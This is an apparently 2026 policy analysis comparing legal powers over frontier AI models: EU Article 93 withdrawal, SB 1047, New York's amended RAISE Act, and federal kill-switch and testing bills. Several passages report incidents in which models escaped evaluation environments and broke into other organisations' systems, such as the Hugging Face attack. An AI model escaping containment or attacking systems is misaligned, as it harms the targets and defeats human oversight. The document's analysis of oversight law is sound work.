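The Illinois AI law leaves existing remedies in place, including the state's Consumer Fraud Act, which lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop deceptive or unfair practices. This remedy would work better against a company that misdescribed its safeguards to customers than against one that quietly skipped an internal test.

SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General a much stronger case for seeking early corrections. Its final text allowed injunctions for a violation even without the harm or imminent threat required for its main penalties. Because the bill also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, a court could have ordered a company to fix a weak safeguard before anyone was hurt.

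### South Korea's ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 40 lets the Ministry of Science and ICT investigate a suspected violation and itself order the company to stop or correct it. The duties the ministry can enforce this way include risk assessment and mitigation for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure the American states use.

Ignoring the order carries a maximum fine of only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. A large foreign developer would more likely comply to protect its reputation and its relations with the government than to avoid the fine.

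| | Who requires the change | Can it go beyond the developer's own promises? | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 | Commission | Yes, after an evaluation raises serious concern | Fine, possibly limits on the model |
| New York, from 2027 | Court, at the Attorney General's request | Rarely | Contempt of court |
| California, under older laws | Court | Possibly, if the state proves unfairness or nuisance | Contempt of court |
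| South Korea | Ministry | Yes, to enforce the Act's risk duties | Small fine, after the grace period |

### What the AI Office has done since August

By early December 2026, the AI Office had not announced any request for measures or binding commitments under Article 93. The only enforcement actions it had made public were requests for information.

The European Commission had expected to rely even more on its usual first step, informal "technical compliance dialogues", once its powers took effect. A company's promises in these dialogues stay informal. The Commission can make a commitment binding only if the company offers it in a separate structured dialogue under Article 93.

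The August requests for information fitted this approach. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that they went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for AI developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could require them to mitigate risks and, in extreme cases, recall their models. The Commission was not using either power at the time.

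The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the requests covered whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. By mid-October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

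In November the Commission sent the two companies further questions. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, these included how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The last question can encourage correction, because a company that has changed nothing has a strong reason to make changes before it replies, since a misleading answer could lead to a fine.

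Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission opens such proceedings with a view to a fine. It does not need to open them before requesting a corrective measure, so it could ask for better containment now if it met the conditions in Article 93.

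Those conditions may be hard to meet because of the dispute over the Act's research exemption. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A correction would be especially useful here, because taking a released model off the market would not secure the environment in which a company tests the next one. But if the exemption applies, the Commission may have no power to require that correction.

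### The case for informal correction

An engineer at the AI Office can informally tell a developer that its filter fails on rephrased questions, and the developer can fix it within days. To request the same fix formally, the Office would have to evaluate the model, establish a serious concern, give the developer time to respond, and possibly defend its decision in court.

Companies may also be more open in informal talks, because a developer that expects help rather than a fine may describe a problem it has not yet solved instead of letting lawyers write every answer. Cornelißen notes that by September the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing them. Cooperation also saves staff time, which matters because only 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect, according to Pisonero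 Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The main objection is that outsiders can see very little of what the talks achieve, because the Commission has not published what it asked the companies to fix or whether they did. The Office held dialogues with developers for a year before August 2026, and that summer models from two leading companies broke into other organisations' systems. This does not prove that the dialogues failed, since they may have prevented worse incidents or dealt with other subjects. In September, journalists asked when one of OpenAI's incident reports had arrived. Regnier would not say, although the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

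Informal contact can also delay formal scrutiny of the companies that need it most. Some developers did not receive the August safety questions because they were already in close dialogue with the Office, but the Office later found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were not enough. If it had relied on them, it might have missed important information about the incidents.

In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others urged the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU relies too heavily on what developers say about themselves and needs staff who can check it. Such staff would also improve informal correction, because they could test a repaired filter themselves instead of relying on the company's account.

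Informal correction probably works best for fixes a developer is willing to make anyway. It is much weaker when a fix would delay a release or make a product less attractive, because the developer can agree in principle and then do little. Christoph warns that if the first structured dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. He thinks binding commitments could become a powerful tool if the Office uses them early and openly.

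Binding commitments would keep much of the speed of an informal agreement and give the Commission a written promise to check the developer's conduct against, but they might not be made public. In competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary of the proposed commitments and invite comments before accepting them. Article 93 has no such requirement, so outsiders will learn what a developer has promised only if the Commission or the company chooses to publish it.

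## Laws that forbid unsafe release but leave the first judgement to the developer

Corrective powers mostly apply once officials have doubts about a model. Legislators in California and New York also tried to act earlier, by banning the release of dangerous models.

Under a ban on unsafe release, an AI developer first decides for itself whether its model is too dangerous to release. Officials who disagree have to prove their case afterwards, and a court may then find the developer's decision unlawful. The developer can therefore release the model if officials do nothing, which it could not do if the law required their approval.

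### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text of SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to use or release a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. An earlier draft told developers to "refrain from" such releases. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this wording arguably required them only to try their best, and proposed a plain prohibition in June 2024.

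Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model that committed certain crimes with limited human oversight. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

The ban covered internal use as well as release, so a company could not have used a dangerous model to write its own code, even if it never released the model. The ban made exceptions for training, "reasonable evaluation" and compliance with the law. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an evaluation, so the ban might not have applied to them, unless a court decided that an evaluation with such weak barriers was not reasonable. Other duties in the bill would still have applied, because they began before training.

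At that stage the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out protections and a testing procedure, and state its requirements "in an objective manner", with enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. A threshold such as "significantly elevated" biological capabilities might be acceptable under SB 53 but would probably not have met this standard.

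The bill also required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. Opponents called this a kill switch, but the bill gave no official the means to operate it, and the developer's protocol had to describe when the developer would use it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, objected that that summer's draft covered models outside the developer's control. The legislature then limited the duty to models the developer controlled, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) notes. A company that published its model's weights would not have had to shut down other people's copies, but it would have had to judge the risk correctly before publishing because it could not recall the weights.

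Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it.

The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the Attorney General. The statement had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would not prevent them. The first statement was due up to 30 days after the model's first use or release, so millions of people might already have been using the model when the company filed it.

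### What the Attorney General could have done

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill in a database of AI laws, lists all the remedies. Before any harm occurred, the Attorney General could have read the unredacted protocol on request, sued over a violation, and asked a court for an injunction or a declaration of what the law required. Developers could have been fined for safety violations only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

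The text lets the Attorney General seek fines only once critical harm is imminent or has occurred, but does not apply that condition to injunctions. Brookings describes the condition as applying to any lawsuit by the Attorney General. The June draft instead allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat, and let the Attorney General seek fines without either.

An injunction would still have been hard to get, because the state would have had to show a threat of irreparable injury. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors at the time, called this bar "high but reachable when truly necessary" in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

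If an employee had told the Attorney General that a model due out in a week had failed its biological tests, the state could have gone straight to court for a temporary order. Because mass death is plainly irreparable, the two sides would have argued about how likely it was. Without the employee's report, the state might not have known about the launch, because the bill did not require developers to notify officials in advance.

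After a disaster, the Attorney General could have sought fines, an injunction and damages, including punitive damages. Calvin notes that the August amendments removed shutdown and deletion of a model from the named remedies. A court could perhaps still have ordered them, because the bill allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate".

### Why SB 1047 was not a licensing law

As written, SB 1047 would not have required developers to apply for a licence or wait for a decision, although opponents sometimes called it a licensing bill. The new Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations and guidance, but it would have had no power over individual models. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". Senator Wiener said he had turned down proposals to make companies get a licence before training, according to Transformer's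 *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

The label was better justified in June 2024, when the committee's amendments would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before they used or released a model. That would have given a private firm something close to an approval power. The final bill replaced the certificate with an annual audit that did not delay release.

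### The RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed a shorter bill based on the same idea, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It required large developers to have a written protocol and appropriate safeguards before deploying a model, and barred them from deploying one that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of the same four kinds or through a crime the model committed without meaningful human intervention. The Attorney General could seek an injunction, and could seek fines without showing any harm.

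The New York State Senate (2026) text that carries out the agreement with Governor Hochul repeals that article and substitutes a new one:

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" | The framework describes "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" |
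| Safeguards | "Implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" | The framework describes "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks" |
| Meaning of "deploy" | "to use a frontier model" or make it available to others | "to make a frontier model available to a third party" |
| Attorney General's remedies | A civil penalty and "injunctive or declaratory relief" | "a civil penalty" |

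New York's law thus lost the release ban and the separate duty to have adequate safeguards. It also lost the duty to keep test records that others could use to repeat the tests, and the Attorney General's right to read the protocol with only the redactions that federal law requires. The new text mentions "due care" only in the legislature's opening findings, which create no duty.

The injunction clause was also removed. Gluck's comparison of the California and New York laws lists injunctive relief among New York's remedies, but the new section on violations provides only for civil penalties. The Attorney General would have to use another law to get an order making a developer run a test it skipped. The act leaves existing remedies in place, and New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, though a single unsafe release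 might not qualify.

The 2026 text still requires developers to write a framework and comply with it, report incidents within 72 hours, and avoid misleading statements. Suppose a company's framework leaves each release decision to a panel of its own experts, and the panel follows every step but approves a model that most outside experts would have held back. The Attorney General could have sued over the release itself under the 2025 text. Because the company followed its framework, the 2026 text allows a suit only if the company misled someone or the framework fails to meet the statute's requirements.

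Developers in New York must follow their own frameworks, so a release ban still applies to any developer that has written one into its framework. The new office in the Department of Financial Services probably could not restore a general ban by regulation, because it can only implement the act and add reporting or publication requirements.

The only flat prohibition on release left in the amended act is its registration rule. The rule blocks even a safe model if its owner has not filed the registration form, and it does not stop an owner who has filed from releasing a dangerous one.

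The original ban may have been in force for eight days in March 2026. The 2025 text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, and on 27 March Hochul signed the amendment that postponed it. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* lists the original as in force from 19 March. Nobody appears to have tried to enforce it during that time.

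California did not revive its ban either. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that SB 53 does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Illinois did not add such a ban.

### Two hard cases for "unreasonable"

The Future of Privacy Forum lists New York's original ban under "strict liability", which usually means that a company is liable however careful it was. The ban differed because it covered only unreasonable risks. The label is still partly accurate, because the ban concerned the danger of the model rather than the developer's effort, so a company that tested carefully but missed something might still have been liable. A court would probably have asked what a careful developer could have known at the time.

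American courts often explain negligence as failing to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Judges rarely calculate this, but the formula helps with hard cases.

#### A small addition to an existing risk

Suppose rival models already leave a 1% chance each year of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people, and a new model with a poor filter would raise this to 1.1%. That increase amounts to ten expected deaths a year, or an expected loss of $100 million if we value each life at $10 million. Leaving out a $2 million filter that would prevent most of that loss looks plainly unreasonable. But if the developer has already installed every safeguard that works and the remaining increase is tiny, the case against release is much weaker.

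The developer might answer that attackers could simply use a rival's model. SB 1047 excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but a rival's covered model did not count as "elsewhere". The bill also excluded harms that the developer's release did not cause or materially enable. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the bill, expected judges to decide this by asking whether the attacker would have caused the harm anyway. A developer might therefore have escaped liability if its model was no more useful than its rivals', but would have had more trouble if the model was even slightly more useful, since an attacker would gain something by switching to it.

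The rival-model argument deserves caution because, if five companies release equally dangerous models and each can point to the other four, the ban restrains none of them.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 included a test of whether a harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Assembly committee removed the test because it led to strange results. For example, the creator of an autonomous robot that stabbed people could have argued that a person with a knife could have done the same.

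New York's 2025 text was more lenient towards developers on this point. Harm inflicted by a human attacker counted only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it, the attack was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. A model that raised the risk from 1% to 1.1% might not have qualified as a substantial factor.

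#### Inconclusive tests

Suppose a developer asks volunteers to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure, half with its model and half without. The volunteers with the model do somewhat better, but the group is too small to rule out chance. May the developer release the model?

Even when results are ambiguous, a one in ten chance that the model gives real help is part of the risk and belongs in P. But under SB 1047 the Attorney General would have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable, which is hard to do with ambiguous results. The ban alone would therefore have favoured release. An approval power usually works against release, because an official who is not convinced can withhold consent.

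The duty of care would have partly compensated for this. A court judging whether a developer took reasonable care would have had to consider the "quality and rigor" of its investigation. If a larger trial would have taken two weeks and settled the question, a company that launched without it would have looked careless. If the best available methods had left the same doubt, the court would have looked at how the company responded, such as by adding filters or releasing the model to a few customers first.

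Until August 2024, SB 1047 set a stricter standard, which required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. An inconclusive trial provides little assurance. The final bill required "reasonable care" instead. Brookings judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous about safety but more predictable in court, which seems right at least when a trial is inconclusive.

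### Is the standard too vague to follow?

Developers must decide now whether to release a model, but the "unreasonable risk" standard sets no numerical threshold. Andreessen Horowitz argued in its letter to Senator Wiener that AI safety also has no standard measurements that a company could use instead. Courts might eventually clarify the terms, but until then companies would hold back useful work for fear of guessing wrong. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* asked how a developer could predict the view of an "unknown judge and jury in 10 years". DWT reports that Governor Hochul similarly wrote that the first RAISE text imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

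The letter also suggested that the bill might be unconstitutionally vague, particularly because it attached criminal penalties. That objection was soon outdated because the August amendments removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications, but the practical concern remained.

Supporters replied that drivers, doctors and café owners must already take reasonable care, and no statute sets a numerical threshold for them either. Brookings notes that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already imposes this duty on AI developers, and that the duty has hundreds of years of precedent. On this view, SB 1047 mostly spelled out what reasonable care means for frontier models. It listed factors for courts to weigh, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and required a state agency to issue guidance every year from 2027.

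The reply is right about the standard but does not address timing. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show an injury, while a developer can break a release ban before anyone is hurt. Andreessen Horowitz made the related point that strict liability for defective products begins only once a company sells or distributes them. The precedents also help less than their age suggests. Courts learned what counts as careful driving from millions of crashes, and nobody wants them to learn what counts as a careful AI release from repeated accidents.

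Comparing a developer with other companies helps only if some of them are careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most other tugs lacked them too, but the court held that a whole industry can fall short of the care required. A frontier developer that copied its rivals' safety practices would therefore have had a decent defence under SB 1047, but not a guaranteed one.

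I think the vagueness objection has force for close decisions in the first few years, but much less for flagrant ones. If a model had failed its developer's own biological tests, the developer would probably not need a court to clarify what "unreasonable" meant. Close decisions were also the least likely to end in an injunction, because the Attorney General would have had to show so much.

A regulator that ruled on each model before release would give developers the certainty they say they want. But Bloomberg Law reports that critics of SB 1047 also disliked the idea of a single body that could set standards for what counts as safe. Developers can have either a general standard whose meaning is somewhat uncertain or an official who gives them a definite answer and may refuse release.

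## Powers to approve, withdraw or shut down a model

People often use "veto" for any official power to keep a model from its users, which covers several different arrangements. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if officials do nothing. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday, and the only official who handles such releases is ill for a month.

If a release needs approval from an official who is away for the month, the model stays off the market until she returns. If the developer only has to file a form, it can file on Monday morning and release the model that afternoon. If the official can only order a withdrawal after release or a shutdown in an emergency, the developer can release the model on Monday, and it stays available all month even if it turns out to be dangerous.

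| Power | Who must act for the model to stay off the market | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Nobody, because the model waits for an official's consent | The developer and its future customers |
| Compulsory filing | Nobody, until the developer files | The developer, which can end the delay by filing |
| Withdrawal after release | An official, with evidence that would survive a court challenge | The public, while officials investigate |
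| Emergency shutdown | An official, within hours or days | The public before the order, and the developer and its customers after it |

If a new model that would earn $10 million a day needs approval before release, a 30-day review postpones $300 million in sales, and an official who is unsure about the model has little reason to hurry. If the official instead has the power to withdraw a model after release, an unsure official leaves it on sale, and the people it might harm bear the risk in the meantime.

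A legislature can also require approval but treat an official's silence as consent after a deadline. This effectively gives the official a power to object, because she has to act in time to stop the release. In the example, the model would be released because the official was ill and missed the deadline.

Neither the EU nor any of the three American states has given an official the power to approve frontier models. The EU can order models withdrawn, and starting in January 2027, New York and Illinois will require a filing. The other powers in this section exist only in proposals.

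### Withdrawal under the EU AI Act

Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the same meanings make sense for models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also reaches customers who already have the model. A restriction could be milder, such as limiting a model to customers whose identity the developer has checked.

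When a model runs on the developer's own servers, a recall mostly means switching off access for European customers. A recall would achieve much less if the developer had published the model's weights, because nobody can retrieve the copies. A recall would also leave the model running outside the EU, where someone could still use it to attack a European hospital.

#### Could the Commission act before release?

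The words "withdraw" and "recall" only make sense for a model that is already available, but "restrict the making available" could also cover one that has not yet been released. The Act treats a model's first supply in the EU as one instance of making it available, so an order not to begin supplying it is arguably a restriction. Developers must also give early notice of their most capable models, which would be less useful if officials then had to wait for the launch before acting. The Commission's procedural rules support the wider reading, since they allow urgent interim measures that keep a model off the market.

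A developer could argue that Article 93 applies to "providers", which the Act defines as those who place a model on the market. It could also rely on the Act's exclusion for pre-market research.

The Commission's case looks strongest when a European launch is close. A company that already sells a model to Americans and has announced a European launch date can hardly call it a research prototype. The Commission would have a much weaker case against a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

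Even on the wider reading, Article 93 gives the Commission no power to approve models. A developer that has met its other duties can release its model without hearing from the Commission first.

#### Does it need to test the model first?

The Commission can probably request a model's withdrawal without evaluating it first, because Article 93 requires an evaluation only before requests for risk mitigation. Christoph describes Article 93 as a power for cases where the AI Office has identified non-compliance or a serious systemic risk, with withdrawal reserved for the most extreme case. A court would probably expect such a finding, since any measure must be "necessary and appropriate", but the evidence could come from a source other than an official evaluation.

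For example, a developer's own incident report might confirm that its agents were hacking hospitals across Europe. Several weeks of official testing would add little, and the attacks would continue in the meantime. But if the only evidence were one worrying research paper, withdrawing the model without testing it would look disproportionate, and a court might annul the decision.

#### If the developer refuses

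A developer that ignores a withdrawal request under Article 93 risks a fine, not an immediate shutdown, because the article does not let officials switch a model off themselves. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Few companies with European offices and customers would openly defy such a request, but a developer might well dispute it in court.

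The larger concern is that withdrawing a model could take too long. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms' duties began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year. If a withdrawal case moved as slowly, the model would stay on the market throughout, unless the Commission used its new and untested power to order interim measures.

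### New York's filing requirement

From 1 January 2027, New York will forbid a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Taken alone, this rule resembles a strict licensing law because it covers development and internal operation as well as release.

According to Gluck, the statement contains the company's identity and business names, its addresses, its owners and three points of contact. A privately held developer must name everyone who has held at least 5% of it or its parent over the past five years, while a publicly traded one names only holders of 50% or more. The company also pays a share of the programme's costs.

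The statement describes the company and does not have to mention any particular model. A developer could file once, release ten models over the next two years, and not have to file again unless its ownership or other reported details changed. The law lets a developer operate only if it has filed, but none of the provisions Gluck lists lets the Department of Financial Services reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous. If the department used its power over the form to add safety questions, a company that gave alarming answers would still have met the filing requirement.

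New York's rule therefore works like business registration and does not give officials the power to approve a model before release. Registration still has some use, because officials will know whom to contact and the department will publish a list of the developers that have filed. It also creates a small risk for companies that change hands. If a new owner forgets to renew the statement, it could become unlawful to operate models that have been available in New York for months.

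The penalty for ignoring the rule is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the costs. The state would probably need a court order under another law to stop an unregistered company from operating a model. Illinois will have the same kind of registration rule, which will be weak as a safety measure for the same reason.

### Proposals to control release

#### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill, resembles an approval law. It would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer had complied with a new testing programme in the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025.

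To comply, the developer must participate in the programme and give the Secretary of Energy whatever materials the programme needs, which may include the model's code, training data and weights. Government testers would then try to break the model's safeguards, measure the chance of incidents such as loss of control, and give the developer a formal report.

The bill does not require a model to pass before release, so a developer could take part in the programme, receive a very poor report and release the model the next day. The Secretary could recommend containment measures but could not order them or block the release.

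The department might still gain some control over timing, because the bill does not define "participate" and sets no deadline for finishing the tests. Officials could argue that a developer has not participated until the department finishes testing its model, and they could keep asking for more materials. A developer would reply that it complied when it handed over everything the department had requested. If the courts sided with the officials, the department could delay a launch by testing slowly, almost as effectively as if it had approval power.

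The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a year-long violation would cost at least $365 million, or about 1.8% of revenue. The minimum fine is a thousand times New York's registration penalty, and it would be enough to make most companies hand over their weights.

The bill defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Developers would have to participate in the programme much earlier, from when they take steps to begin training. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Its main purpose is to gather evidence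 that Congress could later use to decide whether to create an approval power.

A year after introducing the bill, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote. They argued in a September letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and President Donald Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

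#### A power to block in the Senate talks

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

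California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the state to sue to stop an unsafe release, whereas the Senate proposal would require the company to sue if it wanted to release a model officials had objected to. The model would presumably stay off the market in the meantime. As described, the proposal would let officials object to a release but would not require their approval, so a developer could release a model that they had not noticed.

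Officials would have to know what the developer had done before they could object. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan says the main dispute is over who runs the safety tests. If companies ran them all, the government would be judging models on evidence the companies had chosen.

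#### California's ballot initiative

The most detailed recent plan came from outside any legislature. *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) proposed a seven-member California AI Safety Commission that companies would have had to notify before each "Capability Expansion", a term that covered much more than releases. Until the commission wrote its own definition, the term would have included training a model with more than 10^26 operations, reaching five million new Californian users within six months, or letting a model work for more than 24 hours without a human checking in.

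The commission would have certified companies whose protections matched the best that any comparable company had shown to be feasible. A certified company could expand after 14 days' notice, and only an emergency order could stop it. Other companies had to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could delay them for up to 180 days if it made all of these findings:

- The company's plan for preventing harm was materially inadequate in some respect.
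- A certified company had shown that better practices were feasible.
- The deficiency created a material risk of harm.
- Delay was necessary to stop the company from getting ahead of certified competitors with better protections.

If one leading developer had a good filter against biological misuse and its four rivals had poor ones, the commission could certify the first and delay the others until they caught up. It could delay nobody if all five filters were poor, because the initiative expressly barred delay orders in areas where no company had done better. These powers would have removed the advantage of having weaker safeguards than competitors, but they offered little help against a danger that the whole industry had neglected.

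If the commission missed its deadline, its approval was assumed and the company could go ahead. The company could also ask a court to confirm this. Oldham's text allowed the commission to write rules requiring its approval for "high-risk" expansions, but assumed approval seems to have applied to those as well. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* describes "capability licenses" and a power to deny expansions, probably because its summary follows the text first filed in December 2025. The amended text of January 2026 provided for certificates and temporary delays instead.

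The commission could have issued an emergency order regardless of what competitors had done, but it would have needed substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, an imminent loss of human control, or active circumvention of safety controls. The order would have taken effect at once and expired after 14 days, unless the commission held a hearing and extended it for up to 60 days. A company could have asked for a court hearing within 72 hours of filing a challenge. A company that expanded in defiance of a delay or emergency order could have had to pay up to 20% of its Californian revenue during the violation.

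The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the state's neutral budget adviser, estimated that running the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which the companies would generally pay. It also noted that developers might change their research or investment plans in California in response.

The California Secretary of State (2026) announced that Oldham could start collecting signatures for his initiative on 4 February. He needed 546,651 valid signatures to put it on the ballot, but withdrew it on 26 February.

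### Proposals for emergency shutdown

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems and to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting commerce and intelligence officials.

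The bill's trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarises as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The maximum penalty would be more than a third of the daily revenue of a company earning $20 billion a year.

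The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that preceded it, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill excludes incidents that happen during structured tests and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

The bill's revenue test could leave another gap. A system offered to others is covered only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If each new model counts as a new system, a newly released model would have no revenue from the previous year, and the department could not order its shutdown however dangerous it was. The sponsors could fix this by counting the company's revenue, as the state laws do.

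In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. If it doesn't, he will be better placed next year, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the chamber from January.

ARI (2026), a policy group that favours federal AI regulation, proposes a framework in which emergency power is a last resort. The government would examine developers against federal standards from the outset and intervene beyond those standards only when they had not kept up with an imminent threat. A court would promptly review any such intervention. The Kill Switch Act relies much more on officials noticing a crisis after it has started.

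#### California's executive order

The idea also returned in California, two years after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes Newsom's order of 18 September as reviving parts of that bill.

The order did not itself create a shutdown power. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to California law, after consulting experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The agency had to assess whether these measures were technically feasible and likely to work:

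- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large developers
- having verifiers check the frameworks, reports and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover recent losses of control

It also set 2027 deadlines for the agency to carry out two laws on AI auditors that Newsom had just signed. A governor can tell agencies to do such work, but only the legislature can create new duties and penalties for developers.

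#### The November recommendations

The agency's report, published on 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order "an immediate shutdown in an emergency", according to the Governor of California. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

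Testing before release could become an approval power if the legislature barred developers from releasing a model until it passed. The governor's summary does not propose that condition. If the legislature added it, its effect would depend heavily on who chose the tester. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the recommendations would have the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

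The shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. This condition protects companies that are already fixing the problem, and it keeps officials from switching off a service that millions use when a narrower remedy would do. But officials would first have to learn about the danger and establish that the company will not act.

That sequence would have worked badly in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI says it learned only afterwards that it had lost control. The report would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, a large improvement, but officials would still have heard about this attack only after it was over. By its own account, OpenAI's main failure was not detecting the attack, rather than knowingly refusing to stop it. The recommended containment plans, and the requirement that developers show they can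 shut a model down, would probably have helped more than a state order.

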